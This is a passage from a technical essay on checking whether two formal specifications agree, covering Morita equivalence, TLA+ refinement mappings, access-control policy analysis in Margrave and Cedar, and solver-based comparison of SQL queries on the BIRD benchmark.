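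### Specifications about different kinds of object

Definitional equivalence also requires both theories to have the same sorts, which are the types of object that their variables range over. In *Morita Equivalence*, Barrett and Halvorson (2015) argue that this is too strict. Euclidean geometry, for example, can be formulated with only points, only lines, or both. Their simpler example is a pair of theories that both describe a world with two kinds of thing. One has a single sort and two predicates that divide it into two non-empty groups, while the other has two sorts and no axioms.

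Morita equivalence allows definitions of new sorts as well as new predicates. There are four ways to build a sort from existing ones.

| New sort | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Product | ordered pairs | a delivery, made up of a message and a recipient |
| Coproduct | everything from two separate sorts | workers, who are employees or contractors |
| Subsort | the members that meet a condition | messages with attachments |
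| Quotient | groups of related members | conversations, made up of messages in the same thread |

These definitions can expose real disagreements as well as remove false ones. Suppose A forbids any message with an external recipient, while B forbids any delivery to an external recipient. If an assistant addresses a message to a colleague and a customer, A forbids the whole message, but B forbids only the customer's copy. A search can find this case only after someone has defined a delivery as a message paired with a recipient.

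Like definitional extensions, extensions with new sorts are conservative. *Morita Equivalence* also discusses a weaker test, categorical equivalence, which compares the overall structure of each theory's collection of models. Barrett and Halvorson consider it too liberal. These tests are easiest to apply to theories in first-order logic, but many theories in physics are precise without being written that way. *Found in Translation* (Meadows 2025) extends interdefinability to such theories.

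### Why a matching translation proves little

Suppose A and B use the same $n$ true-or-false terms, and the same number of value combinations satisfies each. Then there is always a translation that turns A into B, and another that reverses it.

To prove this, pair each combination that satisfies B with one that satisfies A. There are $2^n$ combinations in all, so equally many remain for A and for B, and these can be paired as well. For a combination $w$ on B's side, let $\pi(w)$ be its partner on A's side. Let $D_w$ be the formula that states the value of every term in $w$, so that it is true in $w$ and in no other combination. Now translate each of A's terms $p$ as follows:

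$$F(p) = \bigvee_{w \,:\, p \text{ is true in } \pi(w)} D_w$$

The large sign joins the formulas with "or", so $F(p)$ is true in $w$ exactly when $p$ is true in $\pi(w)$. The translation leaves "and", "or" and "not" unchanged, so the translation of any formula built from A's terms is true in $w$ exactly when the original formula is true in $\pi(w)$. The pairs were chosen so that $\pi(w)$ satisfies A exactly when $w$ satisfies B, so the translated A is logically equivalent to B. Using the pairs in the other direction gives a translation from B to A, and applying both translations returns a formula equivalent to the original.

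The smallest example is the pair of rules "must disclose" and "must not disclose". The only term, "disclose", can be true or false, and each value satisfies one of the rules. The proof pairs "disclose" being true for A with "disclose" being false for B, so $F$ translates "disclose" as "not disclose". Given this translation as a bridge axiom, a solver returns UNSAT, and the search reports that two opposite rules agree.

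The number of such mappings grows quickly with the size of the vocabulary. Specification B in the message example has four terms and forbids three of their 16 combinations. It can be matched with any other specification that forbids three combinations of four terms in $13! \times 3!$ ways, or about 37 billion.

*The Category of Propositional Theories*, a book chapter, addresses the more general question of whether theories with the same number of models (interpretations that make the theory true) are equivalent. With infinitely many terms, they need not be. For example, a theory with terms $p_0, p_1, \dots$ and no axioms has as many models as one with terms $q_0, q_1, \dots$ in which $q_0$ implies all the others. But $q_0$ is true in exactly one model of the second theory, and no formula is true in exactly one model of the first, because a formula contains only finitely many terms.

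The converse also holds for finite vocabularies, so translations that reverse each other exist only if the same number of combinations satisfies each theory. Definitional equivalence is therefore stricter than a comparison of specifications needs to be. In the message example, A allows seven of its eight combinations and B allows 13 of its 16, so no such pair of translations exists. The search still finds no counterexample under the broad mapping, because it compares only the verdicts and doesn't require A to express B's distinction between personal data and trade secrets.

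One response is to allow only simple mappings, since most of the 37 billion would take long and contrived formulas to write down. Researchers have faced a similar choice when trying to show that a neural network carries out a certain algorithm, which they do by looking for a map between the network's internal states and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the map can take any form, then under mild conditions any algorithm can be mapped perfectly to any network. In the paper's experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for untrained networks with random weights.

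Many researchers therefore allow only linear maps, but that can exclude correct ones. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small networks that store information in a clearly non-linear way after being trained to repeat sequences of symbols. Simplicity is even less of a safeguard for specifications, because replacing "disclose" with "not disclose" or exchanging "arm" and "leg" is about as simple as a mapping can be.

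Evidence about meaning is a better constraint. *Theoretical Equivalence and Duality* (2019) points out that Quine and Glymour both required equivalent theories to agree on observations as well as have a formal translation. Exchanging "electron" and "molecule" passes this test because Quine assumed that observation reports do not depend on either word. Replacing "disclose" with its negation fails because people can read the assistant's message and see whether it disclosed the fact. A mapping between two specifications should therefore start with the terms that people can check against events, such as those for who received a message or whether an approval is on file.

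Evidence for a mapping between vocabularies should concern the terms and not only the verdicts. If someone chooses a mapping because it makes two specifications agree, the specifications' agreement on further cases adds little support for it. In the experiments with random networks, for example, the learned maps also worked on test data not used to fit them. Asking both authors whether the same event counts as a disclosure is more informative. If both answer yes, a mapping that translates "disclosure" as its negation is wrong.

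In the message example, suppose that approval and sign-off are the same event, and that whether a message is confidential depends only on whether it contains personal data and whether it contains trade secrets. There are then 16 possible definitions of *conf*, and only *pii or secret* removes every counterexample. A's author can settle which definition is right by classifying four messages, one for each combination of *pii* and *secret*. If the answers give *pii or secret*, the two specifications agree. If the author is unavailable, shared database fields, written definitions and past decisions can help.

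### Steps of different sizes

Vocabularies can also divide time differently. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who created the specification language TLA+, explains the problem with clocks. In TLA+, a behaviour is a sequence of states, and a step is a move from one state to the next. An hour clock has one variable, $hr$, and its rule for a step is

$$hr' = (hr + 1) \bmod 24$$

where $hr'$ is the value after the step. An hour-minute clock advances by a minute at each step and changes the hour when the minute goes from 59 to 0.

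An hour-minute clock with its minutes covered is a working hour clock. But if the specification of the hour clock requires $hr$ to advance at every step, a search reports the step from 10:58 to 10:59 as a violation. Of the 1,440 steps in a day, 1,416 leave the hour unchanged and would be false violations.

Lamport's solution is to make every specification allow stuttering steps, which leave all its variables unchanged. The rule for the hour clock becomes

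$$hr' = (hr + 1) \bmod 24 \;\;\vee\;\; hr' = hr$$

| Step | Hour must advance | Stuttering allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10:58 to 10:59 | violation | allowed |
| 10:59 to 11:00 | allowed | allowed |
| 10:59 to 12:00 | violation | violation |

The false violation disappears and the faulty jump to 12:00 remains. In *Stuttering Steps*, Lamport (2018) compares a behaviour to the frames of a video. Filming the same clock at a higher frame rate produces more frames in which nothing changes, but the clock still works correctly. He adds that an hour-minute specification without stuttering would imply that no clock displays seconds. On a Microsoft Research page about TLA+, he dates the idea to 1983.

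When stuttering is allowed, a clock that stops forever also satisfies the new rule, so the specification needs a separate condition that the clock keeps advancing. Similarly, an AI agent could approve a refund and never pay it without violating a specification that allows stuttering but has no such condition.

Stuttering covers only steps that change nothing the coarser vocabulary can describe. Suppose A treats moving a file as one step, while B copies the file and then deletes the original. Between B's two steps, the file is in both places. If A has a variable for each location, this state differs from those before and after the move, so the counterexample remains. The difference may also matter in practice, for instance if the file must never exist in two countries at once.

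When the two specifications have different variables, comparing them also requires relating their states. *The existence of refinement mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) defines a refinement mapping as a function from the states of a lower-level specification to those of a higher-level one. It must map each step the lower-level specification permits to a step the higher-level one permits, or to a stuttering step, which leaves the state unchanged. It must also map permitted behaviours to permitted behaviours. If the finer clock stores only the number of minutes since midnight, $t$, the mapping is $hr = \lfloor t/60 \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down. The step from $t = 659$ to $t = 660$ then becomes a step from $hr = 10$ to $hr = 11$.

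A refinement mapping is a set of bridge axioms that define the higher-level variables in terms of the lower-level ones. It works in only one direction. For example, the hour-minute clock implements the hour clock, but not the reverse. The mapping may reinterpret hidden variables but must leave externally visible ones unchanged, so it cannot map "disclose" to "not disclose" if disclosure is visible.

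One specification can implement another even when no refinement mapping exists. *Revisiting Auxiliary Variables* (Merz, 2017) compares a specification that stores every input with one that stores only the largest. Their visible behaviour is the same, but no function can recover the inputs from the maximum. If the largest number is 7, the inputs may have been just 7, or 3 and 7.

The same difficulty can arise with rules for an AI assistant. Suppose both specifications forbid external messages once the assistant has read a confidential file. A lists every file the assistant has read, while B sets a single flag when the assistant reads its first confidential file. Their verdicts always agree, but A's list cannot be reconstructed from B's flag. Adding a history variable to B solves this by recording the files read without affecting what the assistant may do.

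History variables are not always enough, as Jim Saxe showed with an example mentioned in Lamport's notes on *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*. Suppose A secretly assigns a reviewer when a request arrives, while B chooses one only when the review begins. If users learn the reviewer's name only at the end, they cannot tell A and B apart. But a mapping from B to A would have to give the name on arrival, before B has chosen a reviewer. A prophecy variable solves this by predicting B's later choice.

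In the journal version of their paper, Abadi and Lamport (1991) proved that if the lower-level specification implements the higher-level one, adding auxiliary variables to the lower-level one guarantees that a refinement mapping exists. The result holds under the three conditions below.

- The lower-level specification is machine closed, so any finite sequence of steps that its step rules allow can be continued into a permitted behaviour.
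- The higher-level specification has finite invisible nondeterminism, which means roughly that only finitely many sequences of hidden choices can lie behind any finite stretch of visible behaviour.
- The higher-level specification is internally continuous, so if the visible behaviour is permitted but the hidden states are not, a finite part of the behaviour is enough to reveal the fault.

*Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017) gives rules for adding history, prophecy and stuttering variables to a specification. Stuttering variables add steps in which nothing else changes. Variables added under these rules do not change which behaviours the original specification allows, so they cannot hide a violation. Failure to find a refinement mapping without them is only weak evidence of a real difference between the specifications.

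## Access-control policies and situations that cannot occur

An access-control policy determines who may do what with a system's data. Companies often revise these policies, and an administrator who changes one needs to know which requests will now get a different answer. A divergence search can find a request that one version allows and the other denies. Both versions normally share a vocabulary, so the mapping $M$ of the solver test is empty and the accuracy of the result depends entirely on the background axioms $\Gamma$. Missing axioms lead to false differences, and untrue axioms can hide real differences.

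### Margrave and people with two roles

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented Margrave, a program that analyses policies written in XACML. An XACML policy permits a request, denies it, or does not apply because no rule covers it. Margrave treats each attribute value, such as "role = student" or "action = assign", as a true-or-false variable. To compare two policies, it records the pair of results for every combination of values these variables can take, for example "not applicable before, permitted now".

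The paper's main example is a university policy under which faculty assign grades and students receive them. A careless revision gives teaching assistants the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight changes from "not applicable" to "permit", one for each combination of two kinds of grade, two actions (assigning and viewing), and whether the assistant is also registered as a student. Four involve external grades, for which only faculty should be responsible, so an administrator could spot the mistake without having written any requirements for the policy.

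Fisler and colleagues also required that nobody be able to both receive and assign external grades. Margrave first returned a single request containing both actions, which is legal because an XACML attribute can hold several values. After the researchers limited each request to one action and one resource, one counterexample remained, a person who was both faculty and student. It disappeared when they declared the two roles mutually exclusive.

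The same thing can happen when comparing two versions of a policy. Suppose one version lets faculty assign grades, and the other lets faculty assign grades unless they are also students. The versions differ only for a person who has both roles. The axiom $\neg(faculty \wedge student)$ excludes this case from the search, which then reports that the versions are equivalent. But the axiom only restricts the search. The university can still give both roles to a lecturer who takes an evening course, and this lecturer can assign grades under the first version but not the second.

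Later in the example, relatives of faculty get a separate role that lets them take courses and receive grades. Margrave returned a counterexample in which one person has both the faculty and family roles. Fisler and colleagues point out that this happens, for instance when two professors are married, yet they removed the counterexample with another exclusivity constraint. Margrave then marks the professor's requests as excluded, a fourth result that an XACML engine doesn't have. If an XACML engine received these requests, it would apply the rules and let the professor both assign and receive external grades.

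The constraint is justified only if the university ensures that it holds. Fisler and colleagues say that the software that passes requests to the policy engine must produce only the combinations the constraints allow, and that management must decide which roles may overlap. Recording the excluded requests as a separate result lets someone comparing a constrained policy with an unconstrained one see which permissions the constraint removed from consideration.

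Some roles shouldn't be treated as mutually exclusive. In an example from Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, the manual for a later version, two conference policies disagree about someone who is both an author and a reviewer and has been assigned a paper despite a conflict of interest. Many researchers review for conferences to which they submit papers, so an axiom separating the two roles would hide real situations. The assumption that nobody reviews a paper with which they have a conflict is more plausible, but it holds only if the conference enforces it.

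### Groups within groups in Cedar

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer policy language, which AWS uses in its own products and has released as open source. A Cedar policy consists of permit and forbid rules about a principal (whoever makes the request), an action and a resource. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. A schema provides the vocabulary by declaring the types of people and things, their attributes and the possible actions.

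To compare two policies, Cedar's symbolic compiler translates them into a formula that is satisfiable if some request gets different decisions. In one example, a to-do list application lets every user create lists and see the lists they own, while a separate rule forbids interns to create lists. Someone combines the two into a single permit rule with an exception for interns. The counterexample is an intern who asks to see his own lists. The original rules allow this but the combined rule doesn't, because its exception covers seeing lists as well as creating them.

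That difference is real, but the solver could also return an impossible one unless it has facts about groups. In the to-do application, users belong to teams, and teams can belong to other teams. Let $anc(t)$ be the set of all teams that contain team $t$, directly or indirectly. Cutler and colleagues consider the condition that team A is in team B and B is in A. No valid group structure satisfies this condition, but an unconstrained solver can satisfy it by choosing $anc(A) = \{B\}$ and $anc(B) = \{A\}$. If one version of a policy had an extra permit rule with this condition, the search would report a difference that could never arise.

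Two facts rule this out:

$$t \notin anc(t) \qquad\qquad t_2 \in anc(t_1) \Rightarrow anc(t_2) \subseteq anc(t_1)$$

The first fact means that no team contains itself. The second means that membership is transitive, so a team also belongs to every team that contains its parent. Neither fact is enough alone. The structure above satisfies the first, because neither set includes the team it describes. Setting $anc(A) = anc(B) = \{A, B\}$ satisfies the second but not the first. Together, the two facts lead to a contradiction. Since B is in $anc(A)$, everything in $anc(B)$ must be in $anc(A)$ too, including A, which the first fact forbids.

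Stating these facts for all possible teams requires quantifiers ("for every team"), which can make the solver run out of time or return "unknown". Cedar therefore includes them only for the policies' footprint, the entities their expressions refer to. In the example, the footprint is A and B, and four statements are enough: neither team contains itself, and transitivity holds in each direction. For the condition "the principal is in the list's group of readers", the footprint is the principal, the list and the group of readers, whichever entities these are in a given request.

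The solver's answer can still contain an impossible structure outside the footprint. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) gives the example of a learning platform with a rule about courses in the category "CS". The solver returned a course in that category but placed every category inside "All", including "All" itself. A repair step keeps the solver's answer for entities in the footprint and removes the parents of every other entity. The result is a valid structure with "CS" inside "All", and the rule's verdict doesn't change because it depends only on the footprint.

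### What the proofs cover

An analysis is sound if no counterexample exists whenever it reports none, and complete if every counterexample it returns is genuine. By 2024, Cutler and colleagues had proved on paper that Cedar's translation has both properties. Torlak has since proved them in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, for five analyses. These check whether a policy allows every request, whether it denies every request, whether two policies are equivalent, whether they never allow the same request, and whether one allows every request the other allows.

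The proofs assume that the solver is correct. They also apply to the Lean programs, while the service AWS runs is a Rust translation that AWS tests daily against the Lean versions. Even so, the guarantee is unusually strong. According to Torlak, Zelkova, which analyses AWS access policies written in a simpler language, is sound but not complete, so its counterexamples can be false alarms.

Soundness and completeness hold only for what Cedar's documentation calls strongly well-formed data. Groups must obey the two facts above, and no policy, request or record may refer to an entity missing from the data. The second condition depends on the application, which supplies the data for each request. Torlak explains that without it, nearly every interesting property would have a counterexample.

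Suppose one policy permits all access and has a separate rule forbidding access to private files, while another permits access only to files that are not private. With complete data, the two are equivalent. If the application leaves out the file's record, checking whether the file is private causes an error, and a rule that ends in an error has no effect on the decision. The first policy then allows the request because its permit rule still applies, and the second denies it. A missing fact also caused the two encodings of the software rental exception in the copyright experiment to differ.

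AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, which announced an open-source version of the tools in June 2025, promises "precise results without false positives". This holds for the situations that a schema allows, but some of those situations may be impossible in the organisation. A schema can state that users belong to teams, but in the form Cutler and colleagues describe, it cannot rule out a user belonging to two particular teams at once. If a university represents roles as teams, Cedar can return a professor who is also a student as a counterexample, which is valid by the standard of the proof whether or not the university has any such person.

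### Facts about the system and assumptions about the organisation

The background axioms in these examples differ in what makes them true, and therefore in how much checking they need.

| Statement | What makes it true | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| No group contains itself, and membership is transitive | Cedar's data model | nothing further |
| Each request has one action | Cedar's request format, but in XACML only the software that builds requests | that software, for XACML |
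| Every entity a rule refers to is in the data | the application | the application's code |
| Nobody is both faculty and a student | the university's procedures | role records and how people get roles |
| No professor has a relative on the faculty | nothing | already false |

A statement can go into $\Gamma$ without anyone checking the world only if it is true by construction of the system. One test is to ask who could make the statement false. A cycle of groups would be invalid Cedar data, but an administrator could give a student a faculty role by adding them to a second group. The first section's axiom that an AI assistant has no access to personal data also needs checking, because it stops being true when someone changes the assistant's permissions.

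An organisation can enforce the assumption that nobody holds both roles by having the software that assigns roles refuse the second one. Alternatively, it can add a rule that denies the requests in question to anybody with both roles, so that the policy no longer relies on the assumption. Storing each person's role as a single value is riskier because, like the variable `customerType` in AWS's policy checker, it removes the counterexample even though some people, such as the lecturer on the evening course, still have both roles.

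It seems best to run the search both with and without the remaining assumptions. Any counterexample that appears only without them is a situation the organisation has to prevent, and a report that two policies are equivalent should list these situations. Existing role records can show that an assumption is false, but they can't guarantee that it will still be true next year, which is also a weakness of constraints learned from data.

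### Current tools and language models

AWS's open-source tool classifies a new policy as equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning that each allows something the other denies. It does this separately for each combination of user type, action and resource type. In AWS's example, a developer splits a rule for a photo-sharing application into three, one of which forbids access to private photos. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive, because owners can no longer see their own private photos.

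The tools can also return the request and data behind a verdict. A code sample in Rust Digger's *cedar-policy-symcc*, a page about the Rust version of the compiler, runs a counterexample through Cedar's ordinary decision program. This confirms the verdict but doesn't show that the situation can occur. The analysis is also fast. When Torlak analysed eight example applications, the median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve, and the analysis found possible mistakes in three of the applications.

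A language model's fluent description of a policy is a poor substitute for such a comparison. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, had models explain 587 AWS policies and then rebuild each policy from the explanation alone. For reasoning models, the explanations of the original and rebuilt policies were 91 to 96% similar on an embedding measure. The share of rebuilt policies equivalent to the originals ranged from 36 to 94%, depending on the model. Two policies can therefore have nearly the same description and still give different verdicts. When asked whether a policy would allow particular requests, the models were right 59 to 68% of the time. Half the requests were allowed, so guessing would have scored 50%.

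Vatsa and colleagues get better results by having a program calculate exactly which requests a policy allows and using a language model only to simplify the output. A second calculation rejects simplifications that differ too much from the original. Their tool can also describe how two policies differ. In a study where people reviewed policy changes, it raised accuracy on the hardest part from 39% to 93%.

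More recent models still make mistakes when they write policies. In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) gave models a requirement and a schema, then used a solver to check whether each resulting Cedar policy granted all the access it should and no more. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar in at least 97% of cases but passed every check in only 34% and 31% respectively. The models never saw the checks, so some failures may reflect a different reading of the requirement.

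Others are plain errors of logic. Under one requirement, finance managers can pay invoices only in business hours, and the invoice must be approved unless the request comes from the corporate network. If a model writes the network exception as a separate permit rule, that rule also allows payments outside business hours. A divergence search against a correct policy would find this error at once, without a mapping or any assumption about the organisation.

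Developers already use models to write rules for AI agents. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) turns an agent's instructions into Cedar policies and automatically checks them for syntax errors, misuse of the schema and contradictions. A policy can pass all three checks and still misstate the instructions. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) adds a check of meaning. A model translates each rule back into English and compares it with the original sentence, and a person reviews the rules it flags.

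The choice of vocabulary can cause errors that no later check detects. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician who wants her band members to be able to download an album. If the schema records only that a user's role is "band member", members of any band can download it. A better schema links the album to its band and the band to its members. The solver checks a policy using whichever schema it receives, so a reviewer has to catch this mistake in the schema.

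AutoCedar has a person or a model approve small pieces of the schema and requirements before another model writes the policy. On 200 test cases with a fixed schema, it matched the correct policy in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. In another 19 cases, the policy passed all of AutoCedar's checks but was wrong because the approved target was wrong.

When each method also had to write its own schema for a medical records system, direct generation produced a vocabulary that could express 189 of 208 test requests, compared with 181 for AutoCedar. But it decided only 51 of them correctly, compared with 179 for AutoCedar. Direct generation used broad actions and generic resources, which made more requests expressible but lost distinctions that the rules needed.

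## Database queries compared by searching for a distinguishing database

Research on translating English into SQL, the standard language for database queries, produces many pairs of separately written formalizations. Researchers score a translation system on questions for which a person has already written a reference query, so each question has one query written by a person and one by a model. BIRD, a widely used collection, has a development set of about 1,500 such questions over 11 databases in fields such as healthcare, education and sport.

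The person and the model must both use the tables and columns in the database's schema. Neither can invent a predicate or split one into eight, as the coders of the Copyright Act did, so the mapping $M$ of the solver test is empty. Any disagreement must therefore come from something other than vocabulary, such as two readings of the question, a mistake in one of the queries, or a situation that no real database would contain. These causes affect specifications too, but are hard to separate there from differences in vocabulary.

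BIRD's official test runs the system's query and the reference query on one example database and accepts the system's query if the results match. Two queries with different meanings can pass by coincidence. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for any database on which the two queries return different results. This is a divergence search with databases in place of situations and query results in place of verdicts.

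### How the search works

SpotIt extends VeriEQL, an earlier program that turns a pair of queries into a formula for an SMT solver. The paper's small example has one table with a whole-number column called *id*. One query selects every *id* greater than 1, and the other every *id* greater than 2.

Suppose the table has a single row whose *id* is $x$. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the values the two queries return, and let $del_1$ and $del_2$ be true when the corresponding result is empty. The queries then become

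$$(x > 1 \rightarrow (r_1 = x \wedge \neg del_1)) \wedge (x \le 1 \rightarrow del_1)$$

$$(x > 2 \rightarrow (r_2 = x \wedge \neg del_2)) \wedge (x \le 2 \rightarrow del_2)$$

The last condition requires the two results to differ. If $x$ is 1 or less, both results are empty, and if $x$ is 3 or more, both queries return $x$. Only $x = 2$ satisfies the whole formula, because the first query then returns 2 and the second returns nothing. The counterexample is a table with one row, whose *id* is 2.

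For real questions, SpotIt first allows one row per table and then raises the limit step by step to five. The background axioms $\Gamma$ contain the rules declared in the schema, such as that no two patients have the same identifier. The search usually takes a few seconds when a counterexample exists.

Finding no distinguishing database is weaker evidence than finding one. No program can decide the equivalence of SQL queries in general, and *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) stresses that searching every database up to some number of rows proves nothing by itself about larger tables. Suppose one query lists customers with at least six orders and another lists customers with at least seven. If the table of orders can have only five rows, both results are always empty and the search reports no difference. Klopfenstein and colleagues tried limits from one to seven rows on one system's queries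 and found few additional counterexamples beyond three, but these searches cannot reveal differences that need eight or more rows.

Other programs can prove that two queries agree on tables of any size. One of them, QED, cannot produce counterexamples and does not support foreign keys, according to *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026). A foreign key is a rule that a value in one table must also occur in another. A checker that ignores these rules can miss equivalences that hold in every database that follows them.

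### Counterexamples that fail when someone runs the queries

SpotIt builds each counterexample as an actual database and runs both queries on it in the database program SQLite. The two queries returned different results on 93 to 96% of the counterexamples, depending on the system that wrote the queries. On the rest, they returned the same results, although the solver had predicted different ones.

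One of these failures involved queries for the owner of the most viewed post on a website. The solver proposed a database in which every post's view count was NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value. SQL does not specify how to order posts when all their view counts are NULL. VeriEQL kept the rows in their original order while SQLite swapped them, so the predicted difference did not occur. The cause was an imprecise formal model of SQL, which can produce artifacts that neither query author could have prevented.

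Running the queries confirms that they differ on a particular database, but not that the database could exist. The Cedar counterexamples have the same limitation.

### Why measured accuracy fell

Klopfenstein and colleagues obtained ten systems' answers to 1,533 BIRD questions and applied the search to every answer that had passed the official test. The systems' measured accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. CSC-32B dropped from 71.32% to 58.80% and from first place to third.

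The researchers then tested each system's answers on the counterexamples found for the other nine. This lowered accuracy by at most one more point and left CSC-32B in fourth place at 57.82%. The paper calls this variant "SpotIt+", which is also the name of a later, different tool.

The search could not encode about 3 to 6% of the query pairs. Those pairs still counted as passing unless cross-checking happened to separate them, and so did pairs for which the solver ran out of time, so the true number of differences is probably higher. On 135 questions from Spider 2.0, a harder collection, the search could encode only 51% of the pairs for GPT-5 and 61% for another system, OmniSQL. It still found differences in 8 GPT-5 answers and 16 OmniSQL answers that had passed the test.

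A lower score suggests that the official test missed many wrong answers. To check, Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 randomly chosen CSC-32B queries for which the search had found a counterexample. The system's query was wrong in 26% of these cases, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. In most of the rest, the human-written reference query was wrong. The table gives an example of each.

| Question | Reference query | System's query | Cause |
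|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the youngest patient with an abnormal antibody level? | excludes only one of two codes for a normal level | excludes both codes | faulty reference |
| How many male patients tested in 1995–1997 had Behçet's disease and were not admitted? | counts a patient once for each matching examination | counts each patient once | ambiguous question |
| Which college does Katy, who has a given major, attend? | checks the name and the major | checks only the name | wrong prediction |

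In the antibody case, the person had written the equivalent of "not '-' or '+-'". SQL treats the second code as a separate condition that is false, so the query does not exclude patients with that code. Both queries still returned the same date of birth on BIRD's example database. In the Behçet's disease case, both queries returned 2. Counting examinations would be reasonable for someone studying the hospital's workload, while counting patients would be reasonable for someone studying the disease.

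The pattern is clearer when all the systems disagree with the reference. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the official test but differed from the reference in the search. The reference was wrong on 31 of these, three were ambiguous, and the systems were wrong on only two. These 36 are a selected group, so the proportion does not apply to disagreements in general. It does show that a human-written formalization should not be assumed correct when several others contradict it.

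Two larger audits support this. *Automated Validating and Fixing of Text-to-SQL Translation with Execution Consistency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported errors in 768 of BIRD's 1,534 development questions. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) found errors in 263 of the 498 questions (52.8%) in an official subset. Jin and Zhu's team also corrected a random sample of 100 questions and retested 16 systems on them. Twelve scored higher, including CHESS, which rose from 62% to 81%.

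The fall in SpotIt's scores therefore measures how often a system disagrees with the reference, and much of the fall does not reflect the system's quality. The ten systems date from 2024 and 2025. Current models would score differently, but a better model would still disagree with a faulty reference.

### Shared column names and different readings

With a shared schema, nobody has to match one formal vocabulary with another, but each author still has to decide which column an English word refers to. In Jin and Zhu's audit, 58% of the faulty examples contained an error caused by misunderstanding the schema or the data, the most common kind of error.

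Several of the errors they describe are easy to make. One question asks about pupils in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query uses a column for "K-12" enrolment, which also includes kindergarten. In six questions, phrases such as "posted by" should refer to the owner of a post, but the reference queries use the table of people who edited it. "Doctor's diagnosis" could mean either of two columns named *Diagnosis*, one in the patient table and one in the examination table.

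SpotIt found a similar case in a student club's database. One question is about "members" studying environmental engineering. The reference query includes only people whose position is recorded as "Member", while the system's query includes everyone in the club, including the secretary. As with "external" in the first section, one word has two meanings, but here the word is in the question rather than in a shared predicate. The search can expose the ambiguity because the two authors used different columns. If both had made the kindergarten mistake, their queries would have returned the same results and the search would have found nothing.

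Data formats can hide a mistake in the same way. One reference query for the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix sorts lap times stored as text. Text sorting compares characters from left to right, so it places "11:00" before "2:00" even though 11 minutes is longer. No third lap in the example database was long enough to expose the fault, so Jin and Zhu's team added an 11-minute lap.

Researchers also disagree about how many questions are ambiguous. Jin and Zhu's team counted 78 of 498 examples, including those that leave the form of the answer unclear. Yang and colleagues counted 33 of 1,534. Some of this gap must come from how each group distinguished ambiguous questions from wrong queries, so a share such as SpotIt's 10% depends partly on who classifies the examples.

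### Constraints mined from example data

A schema declares only a few of the facts that hold in a real database. It may declare that a column contains whole numbers without ruling out an age of two billion years, so the solver can use such values. *SpotIt+* (Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a tool that mines further constraints from the example database and adds them to $\Gamma$. The name "SpotIt+" here refers to these mined constraints, not to cross-checking.

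The tool looks for five kinds of regularity.

- Range: every value in a column lies between the smallest and largest values in the data.
- Category: a column contains only the values already present, if there are no more than 30 of them.
- Not null: a column with no missing values in the data never has any.
- Functional dependency: one column determines another, as a country code determines a country's name.
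- Ordering: the number in one column is never larger than the number in another.

Some of these regularities are coincidences in the data. In a small table, everyone with the same first name might happen to have the same occupation. A language model therefore judges whether each constraint would hold beyond the example database, and it can widen a range that is too narrow. If the recorded patients are aged 30 to 60, it might change the range to 0–120. This check reduced 6,264 mined constraints to 1,916.

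The table gives accuracy for four of the ten systems. The unrestricted search uses only the rules that the schema declares.

| System | Official test | Unrestricted search | Unchecked constraints | Checked constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-32B | 71.32% | 60.10% | 63.56% | 63.43% |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53% | 60.89% | 63.75% | 63.56% |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.36% | 56.91% | 61.21% | 60.56% |
| SLM-SQL | 63.43% | 52.54% | 56.00% | 55.54% |

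The unrestricted search gives CSC-32B 60.10% here and 58.80% in the earlier paper, so only comparisons within this table show the effect of the constraints. The unrestricted search found differences in about 172 of CSC-32B's answers that had passed the official test. With checked constraints, about 121 remained. Across all ten systems, the checked constraints removed between a quarter and a third of the differences.

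At least some of the 51 differences that disappeared for CSC-32B's answers were probably artifacts. One removed difference concerns the average speed at which a football team builds up play. The reference divides the sum of the speeds by the number of rows, while the system's query uses SQL's built-in average, which ignores rows with a missing speed. The two differ only if a speed is missing, but none is missing in the data, and the language model accepted that none ever would be.

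Every racing driver in the data also has a recorded nationality, but the model rejected the constraint that every driver must have one, and the search returned a driver without one. It kept the constraint that every chemical bond must have a type. These judgments are plausible, but the example data look the same in all three cases. Only someone who knows how people enter the data can say which column might later have a gap, so Tremante and colleagues leave the final choice of constraints to the user.

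A mined constraint describes only past data, unlike a rule that the database enforces, so it needs the same checking as the university's assumption that nobody is both faculty and a student.

### A boundary at 8,000 dollars

One BIRD question asks for types of account that are not eligible for loans, in districts where the average income "exceeds $8000 but is no more than $9000". Let $a$ be a district's average income. The two queries contain these conditions:

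$$\text{reference: } 8000 \le a \le 9000 \qquad \text{system: } 8000 < a \le 9000$$

The conditions differ only when $a = 8000$. The reference is wrong, because an income of 8,000 dollars does not exceed 8,000 dollars. The person had used SQL's *BETWEEN*, which includes both endpoints.

The unrestricted search finds the difference with a counterexample that has a district income of 8,000 and an account type of "2147483648". The solver could return this meaningless account type because no constraint excluded it. The checked constraints limit account types to those in the data, so the new counterexample has the type "DISPONENT", but the income is still 8,000.

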